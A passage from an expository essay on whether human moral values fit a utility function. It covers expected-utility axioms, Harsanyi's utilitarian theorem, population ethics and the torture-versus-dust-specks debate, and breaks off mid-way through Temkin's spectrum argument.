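# Utility functions, moral intuition and moral uncertainty: how should human values be weighed?

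## What does it mean to put human values into a utility function?

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better or more preferred options. Economists and decision theorists use it to describe one person's preferences among holidays, jobs or bets. Philosophers have asked whether it can also represent moral values. People value welfare (how well a life goes for the person living it), but they also value fairness, loyalty and kept promises, and these values conflict. If one formula could score every option on all of them together, people could resolve a moral conflict by comparing two numbers. The rival view is that moral knowledge consists of judgements about cases and a few principles that nobody can rank in advance, and that a formula adds little except the appearance of precision.

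A woman who has promised to meet a friend at four o'clock for some trivial purpose comes across a serious accident on the way and could help the victims. In *The Right and the Good*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) thought it plain that she may break her promise in a case like this. He called her promise and the victims' distress prima facie duties, meaning considerations that each count for an act and decide the matter unless something weightier opposes them. Here the distress is weightier, but the promise keeps some force, since she will feel some compunction towards her friend and ought to make it up to him somehow. She decides without calculation, by studying the situation until she forms a considered opinion, which Ross thought was the most she could ever reach.

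Ross put this conflict in numbers to attack what is now called consequentialism, the idea that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. In his example, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom nobody has promised anything. If only the amount of good matters, we must break the promise to gain one unit. Ross did not believe that anyone would accept this on reflection, and thought only a much larger gap would justify breaking the promise.

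The obvious repair is to subtract 200 units for breaking a promise. Breaking it for B's sake then scores 801, less than the 1,000 for keeping it. If the accident is so bad that helping would produce 5,000 units, breaking the promise scores 4,800, more than keeping it. Both results match Ross's view. But the figure of 200 came from a judgement about when promises should be broken, and someone who already trusts that judgement may wonder what the arithmetic adds.

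### Ranking and measuring

A function u represents a person's preferences if, for any options A and B, u(B) is at least as high as u(A) exactly when she finds B at least as good as A. What else the numbers mean depends on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ordering, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Such a function is *ordinal*, meaning that it represents only the order of her preferences, so its averages can't be used to compare gambles. For example, an even chance of outcomes scored 2 or 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average for an even chance of 0 or 5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which puts it ahead of the first.

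A *cardinal* function also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between options. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926 how to measure these gaps by asking about gambles, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used the same approach in 1944. Suppose the traveller can have either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If she finds the two equally good when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the proportions between the gaps stay the same.

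The method works on the promise too. Consider three outcomes:

- worst: she keeps the appointment and the victims get no help;
- middle: the victims get help and the friend waits in vain;
- best: the victims get help and she keeps the appointment as well.

Suppose she would trade the middle outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst only if the chance of the best were at least 95 per cent. Then the middle outcome has a utility of 0.95 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). The broken promise lowers utility by 0.05 and the missing help lowers it by 1, so on her scale the help matters twenty times as much as the promise.

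### The four axioms

All this assumes that people should judge a gamble by its *expected utility*, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued for this from preferences alone. They set out conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries (options whose outcomes have known probabilities) and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, even if she never thinks about numbers. Modern versions usually have four conditions, or axioms.

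*Completeness* is the condition that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Most people could rank two investment portfolios this way. Completeness also requires a ranking in harder cases, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty.

*Transitivity* is the condition that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea violates it. The standard argument against such preferences is that a trader could use them to take all her money. If she starts with milk, she will swap it for coffee, swap the coffee for tea, and then pay a few pence to swap the tea for milk, because she prefers what she gets each time. She then has milk again but less money,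 and the trader can repeat the cycle until she has none left.

*Continuity* requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. This implies that even a terrible outcome can be worth risking if its chance is small enough. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for ten dollars, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

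*Independence* is the condition that a part common to two gambles makes no difference to which is better. Anyone who prefers tea to coffee, for example, should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. The French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s that people readily violate this condition. In one version of his problem, a ticket is drawn from a hundred. People first choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many of them now choose the chance of $2,500. The only change is that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under either option now pay nothing under either option, which should not matter if independence holds. Some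 theorists conclude that these people are irrational, and others that the independence axiom is wrong. Still others argue that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than merely winning nothing, so the problem misdescribes the outcomes.

In outline, the proof of the theorem starts by ranking the outcomes, which completeness and transitivity make possible. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and we define its utility as the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is the original lottery's expected utility. Since a greater chance of the best outcome is preferable,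 the lottery with the higher expected utility is preferred.

The theorem turns consistent preferences into numbers, but it does not supply the preferences. A miser who would leave the accident victims in the road to save the price of a phone call can satisfy all four axioms, and so can a saint. Stopping at the accident has the higher utility because the woman prefers it, not the other way around, and the function does not record her reasons.

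The numbers also don't measure satisfaction. Two travellers might enjoy Bangkok equally and still answer the lottery question differently, because one of them hates to gamble. *Expected utility* (2002) cites two leading theorists of the 1950s on this point. Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with the older notion of utility in situations without risk, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The twenty-to-one ratio above may therefore partly reflect reluctance to gamble with injured people.

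### Whose utility?

The word "utility" has several meanings in moral arguments. A person's own utility function records what she prefers, whether her preferences are selfish or generous. A moral ranking of outcomes records how she ought to choose, regardless of her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* applies expected utility theory to moral rankings, using utility to measure choiceworthiness, which is how strongly the reasons favour an option. Utility in this sense need not measure how good the results are. An "outcome" can include the act itself and who did it, so a person's own lie may rank worse than the same lie told by someone else. Even if only total welfare matters morally, doubling welfare need not double utility, because a cautious morality might give extra weight to avoiding the worst results.

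*Simple aggregation*, a central part of utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not justify adding different people's utilities. Suppose two travellers rank the three holidays alike and both find Bangkok as good as a three-in-four chance of Cardiff. One may still love Cardiff while the other merely finds it the least bad of the three. Each traveller's utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so adding them requires either a separate way of comparing welfare between people or further premises, such as those from which the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism.

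A moral ranking need not be a sum of welfare. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene review the psychological research and report that people think more happiness is good but also value beauty, biodiversity and wisdom as ends in themselves. Many people also prefer an equal distribution to an unequal one with a higher average.

### Judging without a formula

Ross's judgement that we shouldn't break a promise for one extra unit of good is an *intuition*, a moral judgement that seems true on reflection without being inferred from another. Philosophers often treat intuitions as evidence, much as scientists treat observations, though Caviola and Greene point out that people's intuitions about money are systematically unreliable and ask why moral ones should be any better. *Intuitionism* is the view that some moral truths are known by intuition. Ross's version is pluralist,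 meaning that it has several basic duties with no "one master principle" behind them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) puts it.

*Casuistry* settles a hard case by comparing it with clear ones. It is clearly all right to miss an appointment if you are driving an injured stranger to hospital, but not if you are watching something good on television. To decide whether you may miss it to help a stranger with a flat tyre, the casuist asks which clear case this resembles more, and in what respects.

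*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about which moral view is true, rather than about the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but she is unsure whether buying the meal is permissible because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The distinction between ordinal and cardinal scales also applies to moral views, since one view may only rank her two options while another also implies how much better one is than the other.

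### Three claims

Debates about whether morality fits a utility function tend to run three claims together, so that support for one passes as support for another.

The *descriptive claim* is that some utility function describes the moral judgements people actually make. This is a psychological claim that experiments can count against. If people judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, no utility function fits their judgements. Fitting a utility function to someone's judgements doesn't mean approving of them, since even a perfectly consistent bigot has one.

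The *construction claim* is that some function, however complicated, gives the right verdict in every case. The penalty of 200 units for a broken promise is a crude start on one. It would need refining, because the penalty should presumably be smaller for a promise extracted by threats, and perhaps larger for a promise to a dying parent. The definition of a utility function sets no limit on such refinements. Yudkowsky, in *Fake Utility Functions*, insists that a utility function can contain any number of terms and that human values are many. A mother's love for her daughter, for instance, is not derived from some more general value. He was writing against people who thought they had found one simple goal to program into a superintelligent machine, but his point about values does not depend on machines. Even a correct function might be no use to the woman at the roadside, because it could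 succeed as a criterion of right but fail as a decision procedure. Philosophers use the first term for what makes an act right, and the second for a method a person can follow to work out what to do.

The *explanatory claim*, by far the strongest of the three, is that acts are right because the function scores them highest. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the statement that a suitable utility function exists "a mathematical claim about the structure of permissibility", and accepting that statement commits no one to a view about what morality is made of. Suppose a refined version of the 200-unit charge matched Ross's verdict in every case anyone could think of. Ross could accept it as an accurate table of results and still hold that the woman ought to keep an ordinary promise because she made it. He wrote that people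 who keep their word think "much more of the past than of the future".

The explanatory claim implies the construction claim, because a function cannot explain right verdicts that it fails to give. But a function could give the right verdicts without explaining why they are right, so a theorist who fits a formula to Ross's judgements has not refuted Ross. The descriptive claim is independent of both, since people could judge inconsistently even if morality itself is orderly. Showing that people contradict themselves therefore does not refute utilitarianism. Utilitarians make the explanatory claim in its simplest form, that an act is right because it leads to the largest sum of welfare.

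## What goes wrong when welfare is simply added up?

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, told his readers to add up the good and bad that an act does to each person and take the balance. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham gave no reason for adding people's welfare rather than combining it in some other way, and that his successor John Stuart Mill hardly did better. In 1955 John Harsanyi supplied an argument that remains the best case for adding welfare up.

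### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi considered a fixed group of people and the lotteries that might affect them. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) present in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the theorem has three premises:

- for each person, the ranking of lotteries as better or worse for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory;
- the moral ranking of lotteries, as better or worse overall, satisfies the same axioms;
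- if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall (a *Pareto principle*).

The conclusion is that we can choose a utility function for each person so that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher sum of everyone's expected utilities.

The premises imply that welfare should be summed, even though none of them refers to adding people together. Suppose Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they like in either toss, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good overall.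 Since the moral ranking obeys expected utility theory, each toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. If we set the value of two coconuts at zero, pleasing both people must be worth as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone.

The Pareto principle also makes these values depend on Ann's and Bob's own scales. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, and an apple is as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, her favourite, then giving her the apple has 60 per cent of the moral value of giving her the banana.

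Someone who values equality can deny that the two tosses are equally good. The first toss leaves Ann and Bob both well off or both badly off, while the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Greaves accepts that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected instead to the independence axiom. If Ann and Bob both need the only available kidney, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ann. But if the outcome would be equally good whichever of them got it, independence implies that the toss is no better.

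The three premises alone do not imply utilitarianism. Each person's scale has an arbitrary unit, so the sum might count Ann's interests a thousand times as heavily as Bob's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule this out by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

A harder problem is whether the utilities being added measure welfare at all. The economist Amartya Sen thought they did not, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote him as saying that Harsanyi had proved "primarily a representation theorem". Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. Total welfare is 10 whether two people have 5 each or one has 10 and the other has 0, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Ranking outcomes by the sum of square roots gives priority to the worse off, a view called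 *prioritarianism*, and it satisfies Harsanyi's premises just as utilitarianism does. The two views differ over risk. Under the square-root rule, it is better for a person to have welfare 5 for certain than an even chance of 10 or 0. To get the plain sum of welfare from Harsanyi's theorem, we would have to accept that the two are equally good for her, and so that playing double or nothing with one's whole welfare is as good as not gambling, which few people find plausible at first.

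Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that Sen had any definite quantity in mind. Whether one box is twice the size of another depends on whether we compare their edges, faces or volumes. She thinks that talk of welfare was similarly vague before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to define it using gambles, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but he was not persuaded by the defence of Harsanyi that others had built on it. The dispute matters less for some of the cases below, because a sum of square roots gives more weight to gains for the worst off but still allows enough small gains to outweigh a large loss.

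The theorem also covers only a fixed population. If Cat exists in one outcome and never exists in the other, the Pareto principle does not apply, because we can't compare her welfare in the two. Total and average welfare rank outcomes identically when the number of people is the same, and Harsanyi gave reasons for preferring the average. His theorem therefore does not directly support adding up welfare across populations of different sizes.

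### The monster and the transmitter room

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more welfare from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has 1,000 rations. Each ration is worth 10 units of welfare to a villager and 11 to the monster, no matter how many it has already eaten. If the villagers eat, total welfare is 10,000. If the monster eats everything, the total is 11,000 and the villagers starve. Under simple aggregation, feeding the monster is better because only total welfare counts, not how it is distributed.

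Utilitarians usually answer that real people are not like the utility monster. A tenth meal does less good than a first, so anyone trying to maximise welfare will normally share the food out. Derek Parfit added that we cannot even imagine a life with as much welfare as the monster's. But the problem arises without a monster in an example Sen gave in 1973, where one of two people is disabled and gets half as much welfare as the other from any given income. Even with diminishing returns, maximising their total welfare means giving the disabled person less money, although he would be the worse off of the two if they had equal shares.

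T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a different kind of case, in which electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, but his injury won't get worse if he has to wait. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Suppose the hour of shocks would reduce Jones's welfare by 100,000 units, and the interruption would reduce each viewer's by one. Simply adding up welfare then implies that we should rescue him at once if 90,000 people are watching, but leave him there until the match ends if 110,000 are. Scanlon thought we should rescue him however many people are watching.

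When welfare is simply added up, enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Changing the figures only changes the size of the audience needed. If Jones's hour counts for 100 million units, 200 million viewers will still outweigh him. Giving extra weight to the worst off also only raises the number needed. However, it is uncertain how many people share Scanlon's judgement. Caviola and Greene leave open whether most people think that small differences for many can never outweigh big differences for a few.

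### More people, worse lives

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, applied the same arithmetic to whole populations. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at welfare 100 each, have a total welfare of one trillion. If a life at welfare 1 is barely worth living, a trillion and one such lives have a higher total, so simple aggregation ranks them as better. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. The trade-off here is between how well people live and how many people there are. One group doesn't lose so that another can gain, because the ten billion never exist if the larger population does.

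Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. A life at welfare 1 is by definition worth living, and people who find the conclusion repellent may be picturing a life of misery, which would have welfare below zero. This weakens the objection a little, but even if people in the larger population have nothing to complain about, their lives lack everything that makes life excellent.

One alternative is to rank populations by their average welfare. Caviola and Greene report that people may prefer a world of 1,000 maximally happy people to one of 100,000 who are half as happy. If the maximum is 100, that means preferring a total of 100,000 to a total of 5 million. But the same attention to averages leads some people to approve of adding suffering people to a miserable world, provided the newcomers suffer less than those already there. If 1,000 people live at −100 and another 1,000 join them at −90,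 the average rises from −100 to −95, even though no one is better off and twice as many people are in torment. People rely less on averages when they reflect more carefully. Later impossibility theorems show that no rule for ranking populations can satisfy all of a short list of plausible conditions.

### Torture and dust specks

In October 2007 Yudkowsky asked readers whether they would prefer one person to suffer fifty years of torture or 3^^^3 people to each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye, with no further consequences. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Even if the torture is a trillion trillion times as bad as one speck, the specks add up to far more harm. Yudkowsky chose the torture, while most people choose the specks.

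Like the case of Jones, the example depends on unlimited trade-offs, but its defenders have an argument that does not start by assuming them. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) compares one person in painfully hot water, at 200 degrees Fahrenheit, with 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees. The second is surely worse, since nobody could feel the difference and a hundred times as many people suffer. By the same reasoning, 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse still. After 9,000 steps, the water is at 110 degrees, which is merely uncomfortable, and the number of people in it is a 1 followed by 18,000 zeros. If each step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, this vast mild discomfort is worse than one person's agony. To avoid this conclusion, we must either give up transitivity or find a step at which having a hundred times as many victims,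 each in imperceptibly less pain, is not worse.

One reader replied that the nervous system has such thresholds, because a speck and a torturer set off different nerve fibres. The reader compared this to the way no number of radio waves will do to an electron what a single gamma ray does. But this is about how pain arises within one body. Even if there is a point at which discomfort turns into agony, it doesn't follow that 100 people just below that point matter less than one person just above it.

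Bentham's Bulldog also borrows an argument about risk from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose you can either save everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe or take a one-in-N chance of saving one person from torture, where N is so large that you could take the chance every second for the life of the universe and almost certainly never save anyone. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better. Now suppose that N planets, too far apart to affect one another, each face this choice. If preventing the stubbed toes is better on each planet, it seems better on all of them together. But taking the chance on every planet would save one person from torture on average, so a great many stubbed toes must be worse than one torture. A critic can reply that a risk may be negligible on one planet but not across N of them. If so, the right choice on Earth may depend on what is happening in other galaxies.

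### Who bears the cost

John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, objected that utilitarianism treats a society like a single person and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache, because she is the one who benefits. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning across different people, but however much the viewers enjoy the match, their enjoyment does not compensate Jones. This objection, known as the *separateness of persons*, concerns who bears the harm. An example adapted from a comment on *Seq Rerun Torture vs Dust Specks* shows how it differs from the complaint about distribution. Alice and Bob start with no pain, Charlie with one unit and Dianne with two. We must either give one unit of pain to everybody except Alice or give Alice three units.

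| | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dianne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One unit each for Bob, Charlie and Dianne | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Three units for Alice | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both options end with one person at each level from 0 to 3. The comment extends the example to a trillion units, where the choice is between torturing Alice and giving each of a trillion people a speck's worth of extra pain. An egalitarian who looks only at the final distribution must call the options equally bad, just as a utilitarian must. To prefer spreading the pain, we have to consider what each person stands to lose, and Alice would lose far more than anybody else.

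A reader commenting on Bentham's Bulldog's essay makes a weaker version of the objection, calling the total of many specks a "phantom suffering" that nobody feels. But nobody feels the combined pain of two people with broken legs either, and two people with broken legs are still worse than one. This reply doesn't work against Rawls's version, because that version concerns what we can justify to Jones, who can ask why he should suffer so much for gains that are so small to each person who gets them.

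Harsanyi answered by asking which society you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Behind this veil of ignorance, you would weigh a small risk of suffering Jones's hour of pain against a likely interruption of the football. If the audience is large enough, a rational person might accept the risk, much as people risk crossing a street to pick up ten dollars. Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but he gave the people behind it no probabilities and had them choose the society whose worst-off group would fare best. If Rawls is right, Harsanyi's veil only repeats the original mistake, because it treats losses to different people as risks to one chooser.

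Comparing people one at a time has problems of its own. Taken strictly, it gives us no reason to save five people rather than one from the same injury. *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster* gives the example of one person who faces a million years of torture and another who faces 999,999 years. A rule that always puts the worst-off person first would have us spare the first person one second of torture rather than spare the second all of it. A comment on *Revisiting Torture vs Dust Specks* shows how hard it is to find a middle way. The commenter prefers the specks and insists on counting people one at a time, but leans towards torturing one person for fifty years over torturing a hundred people for forty-nine, and admits having no good way to draw the line.

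### Are the numbers too big for intuition?

Paul Gowder, a critic of Yudkowsky, pointed out that preferring the specks and being a utilitarian both depend on intuition, and that Yudkowsky had not argued for the intuitions on his own side. In his reply, *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), Yudkowsky concedes that in morality "there is nothing else to argue from", but he disputes that all intuitions deserve equal trust.

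The intuition behind adding, as he describes it, is that the value of saving a life here does not depend on how many people are alive on the other side of the universe, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. Dividing a choice into parts should not change the answer either. If a $20 project saves 5,000 people and a $100 project saves 50,000, then someone who splits $100 among five of the smaller projects saves half as many people as she could have.

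There is a theorem behind the remark about distant lives. In 1952 the economist Marcus Fleming proved that a sum of utilities follows from *separability*, the condition that when a choice affects only two people, the situation of everyone else makes no difference to which outcome is better. Harsanyi later elaborated the result. The proof also needs at least three people and a complete, transitive and continuous ranking. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, it uses no probabilities, so it avoids the objections to lotteries, but it does not settle whether the utilities are amounts of welfare. An egalitarian will reject separability, because how unequal an outcome is may depend on how everyone else is doing.

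Continuity rules out *lexical priority*, where one value outranks another so fully that no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. Yudkowsky has a more practical objection to giving torture such priority over specks. Almost any action slightly changes somebody's chance of being tortured, so the higher value would settle every decision. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with noticing the same flaw in Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. If their law against harming humans had strict priority, nobody would ever see them act on the other two laws. This is a good argument against strict priority, but it doesn't rule out caps or thresholds.

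Yudkowsky's best-known claim is that our intuitions about large numbers are worthless because the brain does not multiply. In one study he cites, people gave far more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight that included that child, although the sum needed was the same. He concludes that when lives are at stake, we should follow arithmetic over intuition and "shut up and multiply". He makes an exception for the value of a single event, such as hearing a piece of music, which he accepts can be as complicated as anyone likes.

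People who choose the specks may not be making the same mistake as the donors. *Human errors, human values* asks whether ignoring tiny harms is an error or a value, and says we need a general way to tell the two apart. One reader suggested calling it an error when people respond differently to cases they themselves regard as alike. The donors fail this test, since few of them would say on reflection that rescuing seven more children makes a rescue less worthwhile. Someone who chooses the specks fails it only if she also accepts transitivity and every step from scalding water to lukewarm. That argument would still count against her even if people were excellent at imagining large numbers.

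Still, the evidence about numbers weakens her position. If 3^^^3 specks feel no worse to her than a million, her confidence that they can't outweigh torture is weak evidence about 3^^^3 specks. Her intuition can't support the opposite verdict either, so the case for torture has to rest on the arguments about water and toes. The repugnant conclusion is also a somewhat weaker objection to adding up welfare, because nobody can picture a trillion lives. But difficulty with large numbers doesn't explain why people object to giving a disabled man the smaller income, a case that involves only two people. Nor does it explain why Ross refused to break a promise when breaking it would produce 1,001 units of good and keeping it would produce 1,000.

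## Can a function with more variables repair the sum?

The cases of Jones, the disabled man and the broken promise suggest that a sum of welfare can give the wrong answer, but they don't show that every formula will. A defender of utility functions can include inputs besides welfare, or combine the inputs without summing them, and see whether the wrong answers go away.

Planners and engineers already use formulas of this kind. *Multi-attribute utility theory* combines several values into one utility function. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa offered it to people torn between competing aims as a systematic way to examine their own feelings about the trade-offs.

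### Several values in one formula

Suppose a society cares about welfare and liberty. We score each value from 0 for the worst level in play to 1 for the best, using the same sort of lottery questions as for the traveller's holidays. The simplest way to combine the scores is the additive form:

u = k1u1 + k2u2

Here u1 and u2 are the two scores, and k1 and k2 are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, a dictatorship with full welfare and no liberty scores 0.50, and so does a society with half of each, though many people would much prefer to live in the second.

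The additive form fits only people whose preferences meet a condition called *additive independence*. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* gives a test for this condition that compares two coin tosses. The first toss leads either to full welfare and full liberty or to neither. The second leads either to full welfare without liberty or to full liberty without welfare. Both tosses give an even chance of full welfare and an even chance of full liberty, so someone whose values add up will find them equally good. Ann and Bob's tosses for fruit had the same structure, with two people in place of two values.

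Someone who prefers the first toss thinks that each value is worth more when the other is present. The multiplicative form can represent her preferences:

u = k1u1 + k2u2 + K·k1·k2·u1·u2

The last term counts only when both values are present, and K sets how strongly they interact. Full marks on both must give a utility of 1, so the weight on the last term, K·k1·k2, equals 1 − k1 − k2. If k1 and k2 are both 0.3, this weight is 0.4. Half of each value then scores 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.40, while all of one and none of the other scores 0.30. The first coin toss is worth 0.50 and the second 0.30. If k1 and k2 were both 0.7, the last weight would be −0.4, and the two values would be substitutes, each mattering less when the other is present.

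The multiplicative form also needs a condition, though a weaker one. Under *utility independence*, a person's preferences among gambles with welfare do not depend on how much liberty there is, and vice versa. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) explains that when two values meet this condition, the function must be either additive or multiplicative. He tried the method on the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts, who had no scientific training. She wanted to avoid both shortages and waste, because blood in most American hospitals legally expired after 21 days. Keeney checked that her preferences met the condition, then built a function that he thought represented them reasonably well.

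Moral values may be harder to fit with a formula than blood stocks. More enjoyment usually makes an outcome better, but many people think that a torturer's enjoyment makes his act worse. If so, preferences about enjoyment reverse depending on how cruel its source is, and neither formula fits. We could instead ask a person a separate lottery question about every combination of cruelty and enjoyment. A table of the answers would still be a utility function. But Panchal points out that such answers are difficult to collect and awkward to calculate with, and that the method ignores any pattern in the person's preferences.

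The weights in all these formulas come from people's answers. With Keeney's method, the nurse could work out what her own judgements implied, but not whether she was right to mind shortages as much as she did. Philosophers who try to repair simple aggregation instead propose a formula first and then check it against judgements about cases.

### Repairs for distribution and population

The obvious remedy for Sen's example of the disabled man is to give extra weight to the worse off. Suppose we have 100 units of income to divide between two people. One person's welfare is the square root of her income, and the disabled man gets half as much welfare from the same money. If we maximise total welfare, he gets 20 units. If we maximise the sum of the square roots of their welfare, he gets 39, which is better but still less than half. If we maximise the sum of the logarithms of their welfare, he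 gets 50, and he gets more only under formulas that give even stronger priority to the worse off. To choose among these formulas, we first have to decide what share he ought to have.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a paper on triage and similar decisions, treats both the plain sum and Rawls's rule of putting the worst off first as special cases of a weighted sum. It lets the extra weight for the worse off change with the situation, which gives a planner more freedom to match her judgements but also more choices to make.

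Priority also makes the repugnant conclusion easier to reach. Under the square-root rule, ten billion lives at welfare 100 count for 10 each, or 100 billion in total, and a life at welfare 1 counts for 1. Just over 100 billion barely worthwhile lives therefore outweigh the excellent ones, whereas the plain sum requires over a trillion.

In 1984 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a different repair for that problem, a *critical level* that a life must exceed before it adds any value. If the level is 10, a life at welfare 100 counts for 90 and a life at welfare 1 counts for −9, so no number of lives at welfare 1 can outweigh the ten billion. But a life at welfare 11 counts for 1, so 901 billion of them can. Raising the level to 50 would mean that people in the larger population at least had good lives, but it would also make a billion people at welfare 49 worse than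 a single person at welfare 50. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, calls this a reversed repugnant conclusion.

A critical level has a worse consequence. With the level at 10, adding a hundred people at welfare 1 lowers the total by 900, while adding one person at −100 lowers it by only 110. The formula therefore ranks adding one life of torment above adding a hundred lives worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the *sadistic conclusion*. Ranking populations by average welfare also leads to it. In Sakamoto's example, ten people live at welfare 10. Adding a hundred people at welfare 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9.

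In the 1980s, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considered a compromise between total and average welfare. His formula multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with the size of the population, but more and more slowly. If this multiplier can never exceed 20 billion, no population with an average welfare of 1 can score more than 20 billion, however large it is, while ten billion excellent lives easily can. The formula behaves much like a total when the population is small, but when the population is large the multiplier barely grows, so the formula behaves like an average and again leads to the sadistic conclusion.

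### Thresholds and the spectrum argument

None of these repairs helps Jones, because a large enough audience still outweighs him. A threshold would help. If harms below a certain severity can never outweigh a harm above it, it doesn't matter how many people watch the match or get dust in their eyes.

The argument about ever cooler water in the last section was against thresholds of this kind. Larry Temkin's version concerns a single life, so nobody can answer it by appealing to the separateness of persons. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) starts the argument with two questions that he has asked thousands of people at lectures.

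1. Would you rather have a certain pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long? By Temkin's estimate, over 95 per cent choose the shorter pain.
2. Imagine a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture that you later forget. Would that be better than a life with sixteen bites a month and no torture? Over 95 per cent again say that it would be worse, no matter how long the two lives last.
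3. Now imagine a series of lives, each with fifteen bites a month. The first also contains the two years of torture. Each later life contains a slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long, until the pain in the last life amounts to one more bite a month.
4. According to the answer to the first question, each life in the series is better than the next. If "better than" is transitive, the life with torture is better than the life with one extra bite a month, which contradicts the answer to the second question.

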